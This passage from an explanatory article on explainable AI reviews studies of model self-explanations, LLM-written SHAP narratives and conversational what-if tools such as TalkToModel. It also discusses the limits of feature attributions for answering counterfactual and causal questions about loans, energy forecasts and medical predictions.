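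### Do models' explanations of themselves do better?

Two other studies from 2026 tested language models' explanations of their own answers. Hong and Roth used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and made altered versions of them. Their 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% with them. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. The participants' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. As with the students' ratings of LIME, people's impressions were a poor guide to how much an explanation had helped them.

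Explanations appeared to help language models in the same role far more, raising accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. But the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. In one typical condition, explanations raised the weaker predictor's overall accuracy from 48% to 81%, mostly because it guessed 91% of the time instead of 57%. Its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 84% to 88%. The language models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no answers, so the gains for GPT-5-mini may not carry over to human readers.

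Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, come closer to the loan applicant's situation. They asked 18 models to classify people from short profiles, for example by income or risk of heart disease, and to explain each answer. Five predictor models, four of which were also among the 18, then predicted the answer for a second profile from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. To compare models that are easy and hard to predict, the researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

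$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, eliminating 28% of the errors (the normalised gain). Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. This is stronger evidence than either study by Hong and Roth that prose explanations can help with what-if questions. But neither study of self-explanations included feature attributions, so they don't show whether a SHAP table would have done better or worse.

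Again, some of the benefit was not specific to the model. When Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When the model's answer had stayed the same, predictors wrongly forecast a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, depending on the predictor, and 12% to 20% of the time with one.

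For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the principle still implied continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

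## A language model narrating an energy forecast

Mayne and colleagues tested models that explain their own answers, whereas *Quality Without Usefulness* tests narratives that a language model writes from SHAP values to explain forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one of its five experiments, readers answered what-if questions. Adding the narrative to the SHAP table improved their accuracy by less than five percentage points, a gain that may be due to chance.

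### Sixty weeks in a house near Paris

The data come from one house, where a meter recorded electricity use every minute from December 2006 to November 2010. The researchers summed the readings into weekly totals and trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to forecast the next week's total. The model has nine inputs: consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. They trained it on 140 weeks, in which the household used an average of 177.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a week. On the 60 test weeks that followed, its average error was 20.6 kWh.

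GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative of up to 200 words for every test week, based on the forecast, the inputs, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's past accuracy. The same two models then took the role of a lay reader. They answered questions with or without a narrative, depending on the experiment, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged its own narratives as well as the other's. The five experiments produced 2,730 judgments.

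For the week of 9 November 2009, the average forecast was 177.4 kWh, and XGBoost forecast 175.4 kWh:

| Input | Value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Week of the year | 46 | +24.0 |
| Consumption six weeks earlier | 162.3 kWh | −13.5 |
| Consumption one week earlier | 184.7 kWh | −11.8 |
| The other six inputs together | | −0.7 |

GPT-4o's narrative gave the three largest scores correctly and attributed the two negative ones to "decreases in recent usage". It also stated that the reader could reasonably trust the forecast, with a margin of 25 kWh. The household used 208.2 kWh, about 33 kWh more than the forecast.

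The table doesn't show whether higher consumption one week earlier would have raised the forecast, though someone reading this would probably conclude that it would. Consumption that week was above the training average, yet its score is −11.8. If the model were linear, every extra kWh that week would have lowered the forecast by about 1.6 kWh. XGBoost isn't linear, so the only safe way to find out whether the forecast would rise or fall is to run the model with the higher value.

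### Changing three inputs at once

For the what-if experiment, the researchers changed the three inputs with the largest SHAP values in each week. They raised or lowered past consumption by 25%, moved the week of the year by up to 13 weeks, and added two public holidays. For the November week, this could mean moving the date to August, raising the previous week's consumption to 230.9 kWh, and lowering consumption from six weeks earlier to 121.7 kWh. The reader predicted whether the forecast would rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5%, or stay similar, and the researchers ran XGBoost on the changed inputs to find the right answer.

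| Reader | Correct with SHAP table | Correct with SHAP table and narrative |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 54.2% |
| Both | 53.3% | 57.9% |

The researchers estimate that the narratives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.37 (the odds ratio), with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 2.37. The narratives may therefore have slightly reduced the odds or more than doubled them. The researchers put the probability that the effect was too small to matter at about 28%, far below the 95% they required before concluding that narratives make no practical difference. So the experiment found no clear benefit, but it doesn't rule one out.

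The researchers point out that both conditions beat random guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three possible answers. But always answering "higher" would score 46.7%, the same as GPT-4o with the SHAP table alone, because the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 weeks, fell in 24 and stayed similar in 8. Both readers did worst on the weeks in which the forecast barely moved. They got 3 of 16 of these judgments right without a narrative and 8 of 32 with one.

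The experiment also can't show what SHAP contributed, because the readers had the SHAP table in both conditions. They also knew the inputs, and could have guessed without the SHAP scores that a house near Paris needs less electricity in August than in November. Measuring SHAP's contribution would require a group of readers who had the inputs but no attributions.

The researchers suggest that the narratives had little effect because SHAP values already contain the directional information needed to answer a what-if question. This is true of a linear model if the reader also knows the averages. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof does not guarantee it for a model like XGBoost, and the direction is unclear for the −11.8 in the November table. A better explanation may be that the narrative mostly repeated what the reader already had. Readers still had the full table, so they couldn't lose information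 through the narrative as they could through the fluent rewrites of highlighted text.

The narratives may have helped readers judge when they were right. With a narrative, 71% of readers' highest-confidence answers were correct, compared with 24% of those they rated 3 for confidence. Without one, the figures were 56% and 41%. The paper's two analyses of this pattern give p-values of .019 and .095, so the evidence is weak.

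### Narratives from the wrong week

In three of the other experiments, readers guessed whether the forecast's error was under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or more. The researchers call the first of these experiments a test of forward simulation, but the readers already knew the model's output and were guessing how far it was from the truth. This tests how well readers can judge how much to trust the model rather than how well they can predict what it would do.

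| Experiment | Without narrative | With narrative | Always answering "5–15%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| Guessing the error again, in the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| Guessing after five solved examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% | 45.5% |

None of the differences between the first two columns is significant, and the readers would have done better by giving the same answer every time. The small drop in the first row doesn't show that narratives did harm. In that experiment, 13 of the 120 responses without a narrative and 38 of the 240 with one had no readable confidence rating, and none of these counted as correct. When they are excluded, accuracy is 46.7% without a narrative and 46.5% with one.

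The placebo test checked whether narratives affect readers through their content or merely by being present. Some readers received the narrative for the right week, some received one for a different week, and some received none. All readers received the SHAP table for the right week.

| Narrative | Correct | Average confidence | DeepSeek-R1's confidence | GPT-4o's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
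| None | 45.0% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| Right week | 47.9% | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Wrong week | 45.8% | 3.90 | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Narratives for the right week raised confidence significantly (p = .002), and the rise with narratives for the wrong week just missed significance (p = .051). The difference between the two was not significant, and the researchers conclude that confidence depends on the presence of text rather than its content. The results for individual readers make this less certain. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with the right narrative and only 0.09 with the wrong one, which suggests that it responded to the content. GPT-4o's confidence didn't change with the right narrative and rose slightly with the wrong one.

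The evidence is clearer that the readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With the right narrative, they were equally confident when correct and when wrong (3.95 in both cases).

Most of the extra confidence came before readers saw the narrative. In the first error-guessing experiment, average confidence rose from 3.33 with the inputs alone to 3.81 when readers also had the SHAP values and the model's past accuracy. Adding the narrative raised it to 3.92, but this further increase was not significant. Readers' accuracy did not change significantly at any stage.

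### Corrupted inputs and false reassurance

Only one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* found a significant effect of narratives on accuracy, and in that experiment the narratives lowered it. The researchers corrupted the past consumption figures for all 60 test weeks. For weeks in the colder months, they replaced the past figures with ones at least a fifth below the lowest on record, apart from a little random noise. For weeks in the warmer months, they set the most recent figure about a fifth above the highest on record and made the earlier ones gradually less extreme. They then ran XGBoost and SHAP on these inputs and had the narrators explain the new forecasts. Readers had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

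The readers flagged 30% of the corrupted weeks as unreliable when they had no narrative and 15% when they had one, although they could see the strange figures both times. The narrators had described the attributions for these inputs as if they made sense, and the researchers think this reassured the readers. The narratives described the SHAP values accurately, and the SHAP values were correct for the corrupted inputs.

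Nearly all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55.0% of the corrupted weeks without a narrative and 29.2% with one. GPT-4o flagged few in either case (5.0% and 0.8%). The readers also wrongly flagged fewer uncorrupted weeks when they had a narrative, 1.7% instead of 5.0%. So the narratives may have made the readers more reluctant to flag any forecast, rather than less able to tell good inputs from bad ones. Either way, anyone relying on the readers for a warning would be worse off with the narratives.

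The same could happen with what-if questions that produce unrealistic inputs.

### Would people have done better?

The only readers in the five experiments were two language models, both old by late-2026 standards. They may be poor substitutes for people, since a language model often failed to match people's predictions in Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations. The results also come from one house, one forecasting model, one attribution method and one prompt. That prompt didn't mention what-if questions, so narratives written to help with them might have worked better.

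Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested narratives on 320 people. Participants read descriptions and judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups for each task also saw a narrative in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The narratives did not significantly change accuracy (p = .44), but they made people follow GPT-4o's predictions more often, including the wrong ones.

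This supports the concern about false reassurance, but it is weak evidence about what-if questions. The participants judged real outcomes instead of a model's behaviour, and the narratives gave GPT-4o's reasons for its own predictions without using SHAP values. Marusich and colleagues also describe a more encouraging result from Martens and colleagues (2025), in which people who read narratives based on SHAP tended to understand a model's reasoning much better than those who saw the raw SHAP output.

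### Grading a narrative against the SHAP table

Researchers more often grade the text of a narrative than its effect on readers. In an earlier study by the team that ran the energy experiments, GPT-4o's narratives scored 4.3 out of 5 and DeepSeek-R1's scored 4.7 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. Researchers also commonly check whether the narrative agrees with the attribution.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, introduced the automatic check of ranks, signs and values, in which a second language model extracts them from the narrative for comparison with the SHAP table. If $x_j$ is the rank in the narrative for feature $j$ and $x_j^*$ is the rank in the table, then

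$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of features with } x_j = x_j^*}{\text{number of features with a stated } x_j}.$$

Sign accuracy and value accuracy work the same way. The second model also extracts any general assumption behind the explanation, such as the idea that football fans dislike aggressive play. The table contains nothing to compare that assumption with, so it doesn't count towards these scores. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assume that the SHAP table is correct, so a narrative can score 100% by repeating a misleading attribution.

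The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* feeds the results of this check back to the narrator so that it can correct its mistakes. The researchers started with 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3, each covering four features. Of these, 31 contained at least one error. Ranks were right 90.0% of the time, signs 95.8% and values 99.0%. These were the worst of four sets that the researchers generated, which they chose to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both checker and narrator, two rounds of revision reduced the number of faulty narratives from 30 to 3. (The checker had found one fewer error-ridden narrative than the original count, because its readings of the same text can vary.)

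The checker reported some of the remaining errors by mistake. If a narrative describes one feature's effect as "slight" and the next as "minor", the checker may read the ranks in the wrong order. Other errors occurred because the narrator relied on common sense rather than the table. For one student, a lack of family support had a positive SHAP value for passing, but the narrator presented it as a disadvantage. Another language model, added to make the prose more coherent, suggested grouping the positive factors together or reversing a surprising effect. After two rounds, 28 narratives were faulty instead of 3.

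Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found much larger differences between narrators. They used four datasets on credit, employment and education, with 100 people from each who had received an unfavourable decision. The narrators had to explain the three features with the largest SHAP values.

| Narrator | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
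|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in employees' favour in one dataset, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives, with the explanation that greater experience goes with stability. More women than men had this much experience, which is partly why GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of the women and 70% of the men.

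These checks matter because someone who receives the wrong sign has an inaccurate account of the attribution. The best narrators now make few such mistakes, but a narrator that made none could still give wrong answers to what-if questions.

### A perfect score for untested advice

Van den Bulck and colleagues print one narrative in full, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in the German Credit data. The credit model predicted a 70% risk, and the lender refuses anyone at 25% or above. Claude wrote that the 48-month loan duration counted most against the applicant, followed by a low checking account balance, and that the credit history helped. The narrative's values, signs and ranks are all correct, so it scores 100% on each measure.

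The narrative then recommends a "significantly shorter loan duration, ideally closer to 18 months", which is about the average among approved applicants. The prompt included an instruction to explain what the applicant should do next. But the grading covers only the narrative's claims about the applicant's existing data and the prediction already made, and doesn't include running the model on an 18-month loan.

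The SHAP table isn't enough to determine whether the advice would work. As in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof, two models could have the same prediction and SHAP values for this applicant but different predictions for an 18-month loan, and the same narrative would score 100% for both.

Shortening the loan would also raise the monthly instalment. The applicant asked for 5,096 Deutschmarks, which is about 106 a month over 48 months and 283 a month over 18, before interest. The German Credit data includes the instalment as a share of disposable income, so this increase could affect the prediction too.

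The narrative also suggests borrowing less, because the amount is nearly double the average for approved applicants. The narrator had no SHAP value for the loan amount, since the prompt included scores for only the top three features. The grading confirms that the applicant asked for 5,096 Deutschmarks, but not that asking for less would help. Feeding these grades back to the narrator wouldn't expose the problem either, because in the basic version of the March 2026 system, revision stops as soon as the narrative matches the table.

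## Answering what-if questions about a loan: from the attribution alone and by running the model

Running the credit model once would have shown whether an 18-month loan would help the German Credit applicant. A narrator that can't run the model can still answer some what-if questions correctly. An invented dialogue about a loan shows which ones.

### One table, two lenders

A lender has just approved an applicant. It scores her on savings, $a$, and income, $b$, in units that make both equal to 1 for her, and it approves anyone with at least 2 points. She gets 4. The baseline is a person with no savings and no income, and her attribution is 2 for savings and 2 for income. The narrator has these numbers but not the lender's formula, which could be either

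$$2a + 2b \quad\text{or}\quad 4ab.$$

Under the first formula, each feature adds 2 points. Under the second, the feature included first adds nothing and the other adds 4, so each has a Shapley value of 2, the average over the two orders. Integrated Gradients also gives each feature 2 under both formulas.

The applicant is thinking of buying a car. She asks whether the lender would still approve her if she spent all her savings on it, and what would happen if she then lost her job too. She also asks what her score would be if she didn't buy the car and increased her savings by half.

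| Change | Score under $2a+2b$ | Score under $4ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Savings fall to 0 | 2 (approve) | 0 (refuse) |
| Savings and income both fall to 0 | 0 (refuse) | 0 (refuse) |
| Savings rise to 1.5 | 5 (approve) | 6 (approve) |

The narrator can't answer the question about the car, because the two lenders would make opposite decisions and their attributions are identical.

We can use the attributions to work out what her score would be if she lost both her savings and her income, because that application is the baseline. By completeness, the attributions add up to her score minus the baseline score. They add up to 4 and her score is 4, so the baseline score is 0. This works only because the baseline is a single input. If the baseline were the lender's other applicants, completeness would give their average score, which might not be the score of any particular person.

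The narrator can't give the score after the rise in savings, or even safely say that the lender would still approve her. The formula $8a - 6a^2 + 2b$ also gives her 4 points and attributions of 2 and 2, yet with savings of 1.5 her score would be 0.5. Few lenders would lower a score because savings rose, but a score that rises and then falls would be quite plausible if $a$ were the number of credit accounts she holds.

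### What a narrator can say

How many of these questions the narrator can answer depends on what it knows besides the attribution.

| What the narrator knows | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| Score, attributions, baseline and cut-off | How much each feature contributed, the score with both features at the baseline, and whether a different cut-off would change the decision |
| The above, and that the model is additive | The score with either feature alone at the baseline |
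| The above, and that the model is linear, with the applicant's own values | The score for any savings and income |

Answering the question about a different cut-off doesn't require knowing the formula, because the application stays the same. With 4 points, she would pass at a cut-off of 3 and fail at 5.

If the narrator knows that the model is additive, it can subtract the 2 points for savings and correctly say that she would have 2 points without them. Additivity isn't enough to predict her score with savings of 1.5, since the nonlinear model $8a - 6a^2 + 2b$ is additive too. If the model is linear, each unit of savings adds $2/(1-0) = 2$ points, so another half unit takes her to 5. The narrator would have to learn from the lender that the model is additive or linear.

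Without such information, the narrator has to either decline to answer the questions about changing savings alone or have someone run the model. The same goes for "What is the smallest change that would lose me the loan?"

A bad reply to the car question would be: "Yes. Your savings added 2 points, so without them you would have 2, which is just enough." The arithmetic is correct, but an applicant who trusts this reply and spends her savings will lose the loan if the formula is $4ab$. The checker in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* wouldn't flag the reply, because the 2 points match the table.

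A good reply from a narrator without access to the model would be: "I can't tell from these scores. They compare you with someone who has no savings or income, and they don't show how the lender would score your income alone. I suggest asking the lender to check an application with no savings before you buy the car."

If the narrator can run the model and the formula is $4ab$, it can answer, "I can't tell this from the attribution, so I ran the model with your savings at 0 and your income unchanged. Your score would fall from 4 to 0, and the lender would refuse the loan."

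Xuan and colleagues tested replies of this kind, which explain the limit and then supply the missing information. In an online study that followed their interviews, 158 people saw SHAP charts for the same credit-limit model. One group saw only the charts and a short note. A second group could also question a chatbot that explained what the chart couldn't show, and a third group's chatbot did this and then gave a more suitable explanation. Then, without a chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. The correct answer to six of them, including whether the score would rise if a feature increased, was "cannot tell from this explanation".

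| Group | Correct when the chart couldn't answer | Correct when it could |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| Chatbot explains the limit | 49.7% | 79.2% |
| Chatbot explains the limit and supplies another explanation | 65.7% | 80.4% |

The groups with chatbots also did better on the questions that the chart could answer, so they hadn't just learned to say "cannot tell" every time. The study had no group whose chatbot supplied the other explanation without mentioning the limit. In the earlier interviews, though, people often kept their misreading after seeing a more suitable explanation, because they hadn't been told it was wrong.

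Participants in the chatbot groups, some of whom saw a different type of chart, asked whatever they liked, and a language model classified 77.5% of their questions as ones their chart couldn't answer. A narrator with only an attribution would often have to decline to answer.

### TalkToModel

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that answers what-if questions by running the model. It works with any tabular dataset and classifier. To set it up for a new dataset, the system builds a small formal language from the dataset's feature names and about two dozen operations, such as "filter", "change" and "predict". It then generates 20,000 to 40,000 example questions with their translations into this language, and a language model trains on them. After that, it handles each question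 in three steps:

1. The language model translates the question into the formal language. At every step, the system blocks any word that would break the grammar, so the result is always something it can run.
2. The system carries out the operations on the data and the model.
3. It puts the results into prewritten sentences.

In one example, a user asks how diabetes predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index (BMI) increased by 10. The system selects these patients, adds 10 to their BMI and runs the classifier on the altered records. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user can then ask "what if you instead…" without repeating which patients they mean, because the language has operations that retrieve the previous selection.

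For the applicant with the car, TalkToModel would set savings to 0, run the lender's formula and report the result, whatever the formula's shape. The system answers by filling in templates, so the language model can't add a plausible reason or change a number.

TalkToModel uses attributions for questions about which features matter, and even there it runs the model on changed inputs to choose among them. It computes several LIME explanations and one from SHAP, adds small random changes $\epsilon_n$ to the top-ranked features of each, and measures how far the output moves on average:

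$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|,$$

where $m$ is 1 for the features it changes and 0 for the others. The user gets the explanation whose top features move the output most. This favours rankings that say something about small changes.

The weak point is the translation. On questions that crowdworkers had rephrased, the best language model's translation was exactly right for 63.5% of those about German credit data, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 76.8% of those about diabetes. It did much worse on combinations of operations missing from its training examples, with 24.1% to 51.2% correct. If the system mistranslates a question, it can correctly answer a different question from the one the user asked.

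Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard that offers similar functions. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals each answered five questions about a diabetes model with each tool, and could choose "could not determine" as an answer.

| Group and tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
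| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

If unanswered questions are counted as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. About 73% of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the professionals. One professional wrote that they would nearly always rather look at the data themselves.

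These large differences mostly show that people find information more easily by asking for it. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for individual predictions, which required finding the right tab and patient. The study didn't compare people who could run the model with people who had only an attribution.

### Newer tools and where they can go wrong

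More recent systems use general-purpose language models that can call functions, so they don't need a special grammar or training examples. The language model receives a description of each available function and replies with the one to call and the values to use. This makes the systems easier to set up, but users can still get a wrong answer in several ways even when the predictive model runs correctly.

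One possible error is that the language model requests the wrong run. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on questions about an energy forecast. The best chose exactly the right function calls for 93% to 94% of the requests, and the weakest two for 74% to 79%. The paper compares the best result with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but that was TalkToModel's highest figure on three datasets, and the questions were different.

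Dey and Kumar (2026), in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, built an agent for simulated loan decisions. If a user asks "what if customer 123 had a Master's degree", the agent changes the education field in that customer's record, runs a predictive model on it and puts the result into a sentence. In a test on 50 questions, the better of two versions called the right function 98% of the time and the other 90%, but the better version picked up only 89% of the requested changes. If it misses one, the user gets a prediction for a different application from the one they asked about, possibly with no sign of the error.

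Incomplete questions cause similar errors. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) tested six language models in a version of the Explainability Assistant for heart disease. When a request didn't specify a patient, two of the models sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. One of these two, GPT-5.4-mini, handled only half of the incomplete requests correctly, compared with 91% for the two versions of Gemma 4.

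A system can also answer without running anything. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's grammar and templates with a single language model and eleven functions, including one for what-if questions. The language model first determines whether to call a function. If it doesn't call one, it answers from its own knowledge, so its answer to a question about this applicant's savings would be a guess. The language model chose the correct function in 86% to 96% of the paper's tests. Those figures don't measure whether it passed the correct values to the function, which matters just as much for a what-if question.

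Choosing the wrong function can also bring back the original problem. The assistant in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) has both SHAP and a what-if tool, and in one version GPT-4 selects the explanation and elaborates on it. If GPT-4 chose SHAP for the question about the car, the applicant would again get two scores of 2.

Even after a correct run, the language model may misreport the result. Nguyen and colleagues found that the function's output fully supported 91.5% of their system's answers in one test and 93.6% in another. Barbu and colleagues avoid this risk by never showing the results to the language model. It writes a sentence about what it is going to do, such as "I will retrieve the prediction for patient 42", and the software displays the output separately in a fixed template. This also keeps patients' records away from the company that runs the language model. But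 the language model then can't detect a strange result and correct its request.

Finally, the system may run the wrong predictive model. To save time, Dey and Kumar's better version used a small neural network trained to imitate a much larger model. The two were almost equally accurate, at 84.5% and 85.0%, but they could still disagree about a particular applicant. An answer from the small network is reliable only if the lender uses that network to decide on the loan.

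The user studies of these tools are small. Three energy specialists together gave 14 correct answers out of 15 with a dashboard and 15 out of 15 with the Explainability Assistant. In the heart-disease study, all five participants whose answers the researchers kept correctly predicted the effect of changing one feature, both with the assistant and with a dashboard, since both tools could run the model. On a question about attributions, four of the five correctly identified the top feature for a patient with the assistant, but with the dashboard all five named the top feature for the model as a whole. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 30 participants completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns with the researchers' system than with the original TalkToModel.

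### One query or 20,000

"What if I spent all my savings?" specifies every value in the new application, so running the model once answers it, even if the model isn't linear, additive or smooth. The impossibility proof by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns readers who have only the attribution scores, so it doesn't apply here.

Questions about a whole range of values take more runs. An auditor might ask whether a model responds at all to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can answer this question with any desired reliability, provided the output can't change faster than some known rate $L$. The auditor picks $n$ random values within a range of width $\delta$, runs the model on each, and concludes that the model responds to the feature if the output changes.

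If the model ignores the feature, this test never gives a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. If the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, the probability of detecting it is

$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

The fraction comes from the limit on how fast the output can change. The output can rise by $\varepsilon$ and fall back only over a stretch of inputs at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so a random value lands in that stretch with probability at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. Each further run at a random value raises the chance that at least one lands there.

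Suppose $L$ is 1 and the auditor wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. The fraction is then 0.4, and five runs have about a 92% chance of detecting the change.

With ten features, such as ten pixels where the watermark appears, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to get a sensitivity above 90%. They need so many because most runs miss the region where the output moves. As a rough calculation, if that region covers 0.4 of each feature's range, it contains only $0.4^{10}$, or about 1/10,000, of all the combinations. They also show that no test can do much better in the worst case, although models with more structure may need far fewer runs.

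Whether 20,000 runs are practical depends on the model. On an ordinary processor, Dey and Kumar's large model took 12.6 seconds per prediction, so 20,000 runs in sequence would take about 70 hours. The small network would finish them in about 2 minutes, at under 6 milliseconds each. Even the large model would be fast enough to answer the question about the car.

An applicant who doesn't have a particular change in mind needs a search, which falls between these two cases. *Show Me How* (2025) describes a conversational agent that suggests changes to people using a heart-disease model, and reports a test of it with 34 participants. As with the counterfactual generators, a failed search doesn't prove that no change would work.

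### What running the model doesn't answer

A what-if tool keeps every feature the question doesn't name fixed, although a change in income may also change savings, as in Karimi and colleagues' example. Suppose the applicant asks what would happen if her income halved. The first lender's score would be 3 and the second's 2, so both would still approve her. But if she then lived on her savings until half were gone, the scores would be 2 and 1, and the second lender would refuse her. Both runs are correct, and the narrator can't tell from the model which one describes her future. It should at least say that it kept her savings fixed and offer to run the model again with lower savings.

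The changed input may also be unlike anything in the training data. In the TalkToModel example, adding 10 to everyone's BMI would give very heavy patients a value that few people in the data have, if any. The classifier still returns a prediction for them, but it may be based on little evidence. Barbu and colleagues keep their system's suggested counterfactuals within the range of the training data. That rules out impossible values of a single feature but not impossible combinations, like the smaller loan with an unchanged instalment in the Lending Club study.

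Running the lender's model on an unusual application still shows what the model would output, and that output determines the decision if the lender follows the model. The output is less useful for judging whether the applicant would repay the loan.

This difference between a model's output and the real outcome matters even more in medicine. In an example from Slack and colleagues, TalkToModel outputs that decreasing glucose "will decrease the chance by 20%". This is a change in the model's predicted chance of diabetes, but a patient could easily think that lowering their glucose will reduce their actual risk by that much.

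SHAP's own documentation warns against this mistake. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so that they know the true effect of every feature. They train a model to predict who will renew and use SHAP to plot how its predictions vary with each feature. Several of the patterns would mislead a company that wanted to keep more customers:

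| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None, and encountering bugs reduces renewals |
| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewals | None |
| State of the economy | Better economy, more renewals | Positive |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they find and report more bugs. They also renew more often. The model has no data on need, so it uses bug reports as a sign of it. This helps it predict renewals, but it doesn't mean that adding bugs would increase them. Discounts look harmful because the sales team gives the biggest ones to customers who seem least interested. The economy is the only feature unrelated to the other causes of renewal, and the only one for which the model's pattern matches the true effect.

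Dillon and colleagues write that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal", and neither does running the model on changed inputs. A what-if tool could correctly show that the model predicts a higher chance of renewal for a customer with more bug reports, even if the extra reports don't make the customer more likely to renew.

In their simulation, one feature also affects another. Sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, and both encourage renewal. The model splits the credit between them, so its pattern for sales calls understates the effect of an extra call. A tool that added a call but left the number of interactions unchanged would also miss the part of the effect that comes through those interactions.

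Better statistics can fix some of these errors. Advertising spend is misleading because it follows monthly usage and recent upgrades, which the company records. When Dillon and colleagues adjusted for the recorded features, they correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). The same method still wrongly estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because the company has no measure of how much customers need the product. To find out what a bigger discount would do, the company would have to vary discounts at random, or find a case where they had already varied almost at random.
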